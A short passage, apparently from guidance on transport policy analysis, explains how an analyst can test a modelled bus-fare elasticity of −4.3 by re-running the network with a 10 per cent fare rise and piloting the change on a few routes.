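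Finally, the analyst should test whether the explanation holds for changes of the size under consideration. An elasticity of −4.3 implies that raising the fare by 10 per cent would reduce the probability of taking the bus by about 43 per cent. The analyst can check this by raising the fare by 10 per cent in the data and running the network again. If the predicted fall is only 20 per cent, the official should use that figure instead, and try the new fare on a few routes before changing it everywhere.
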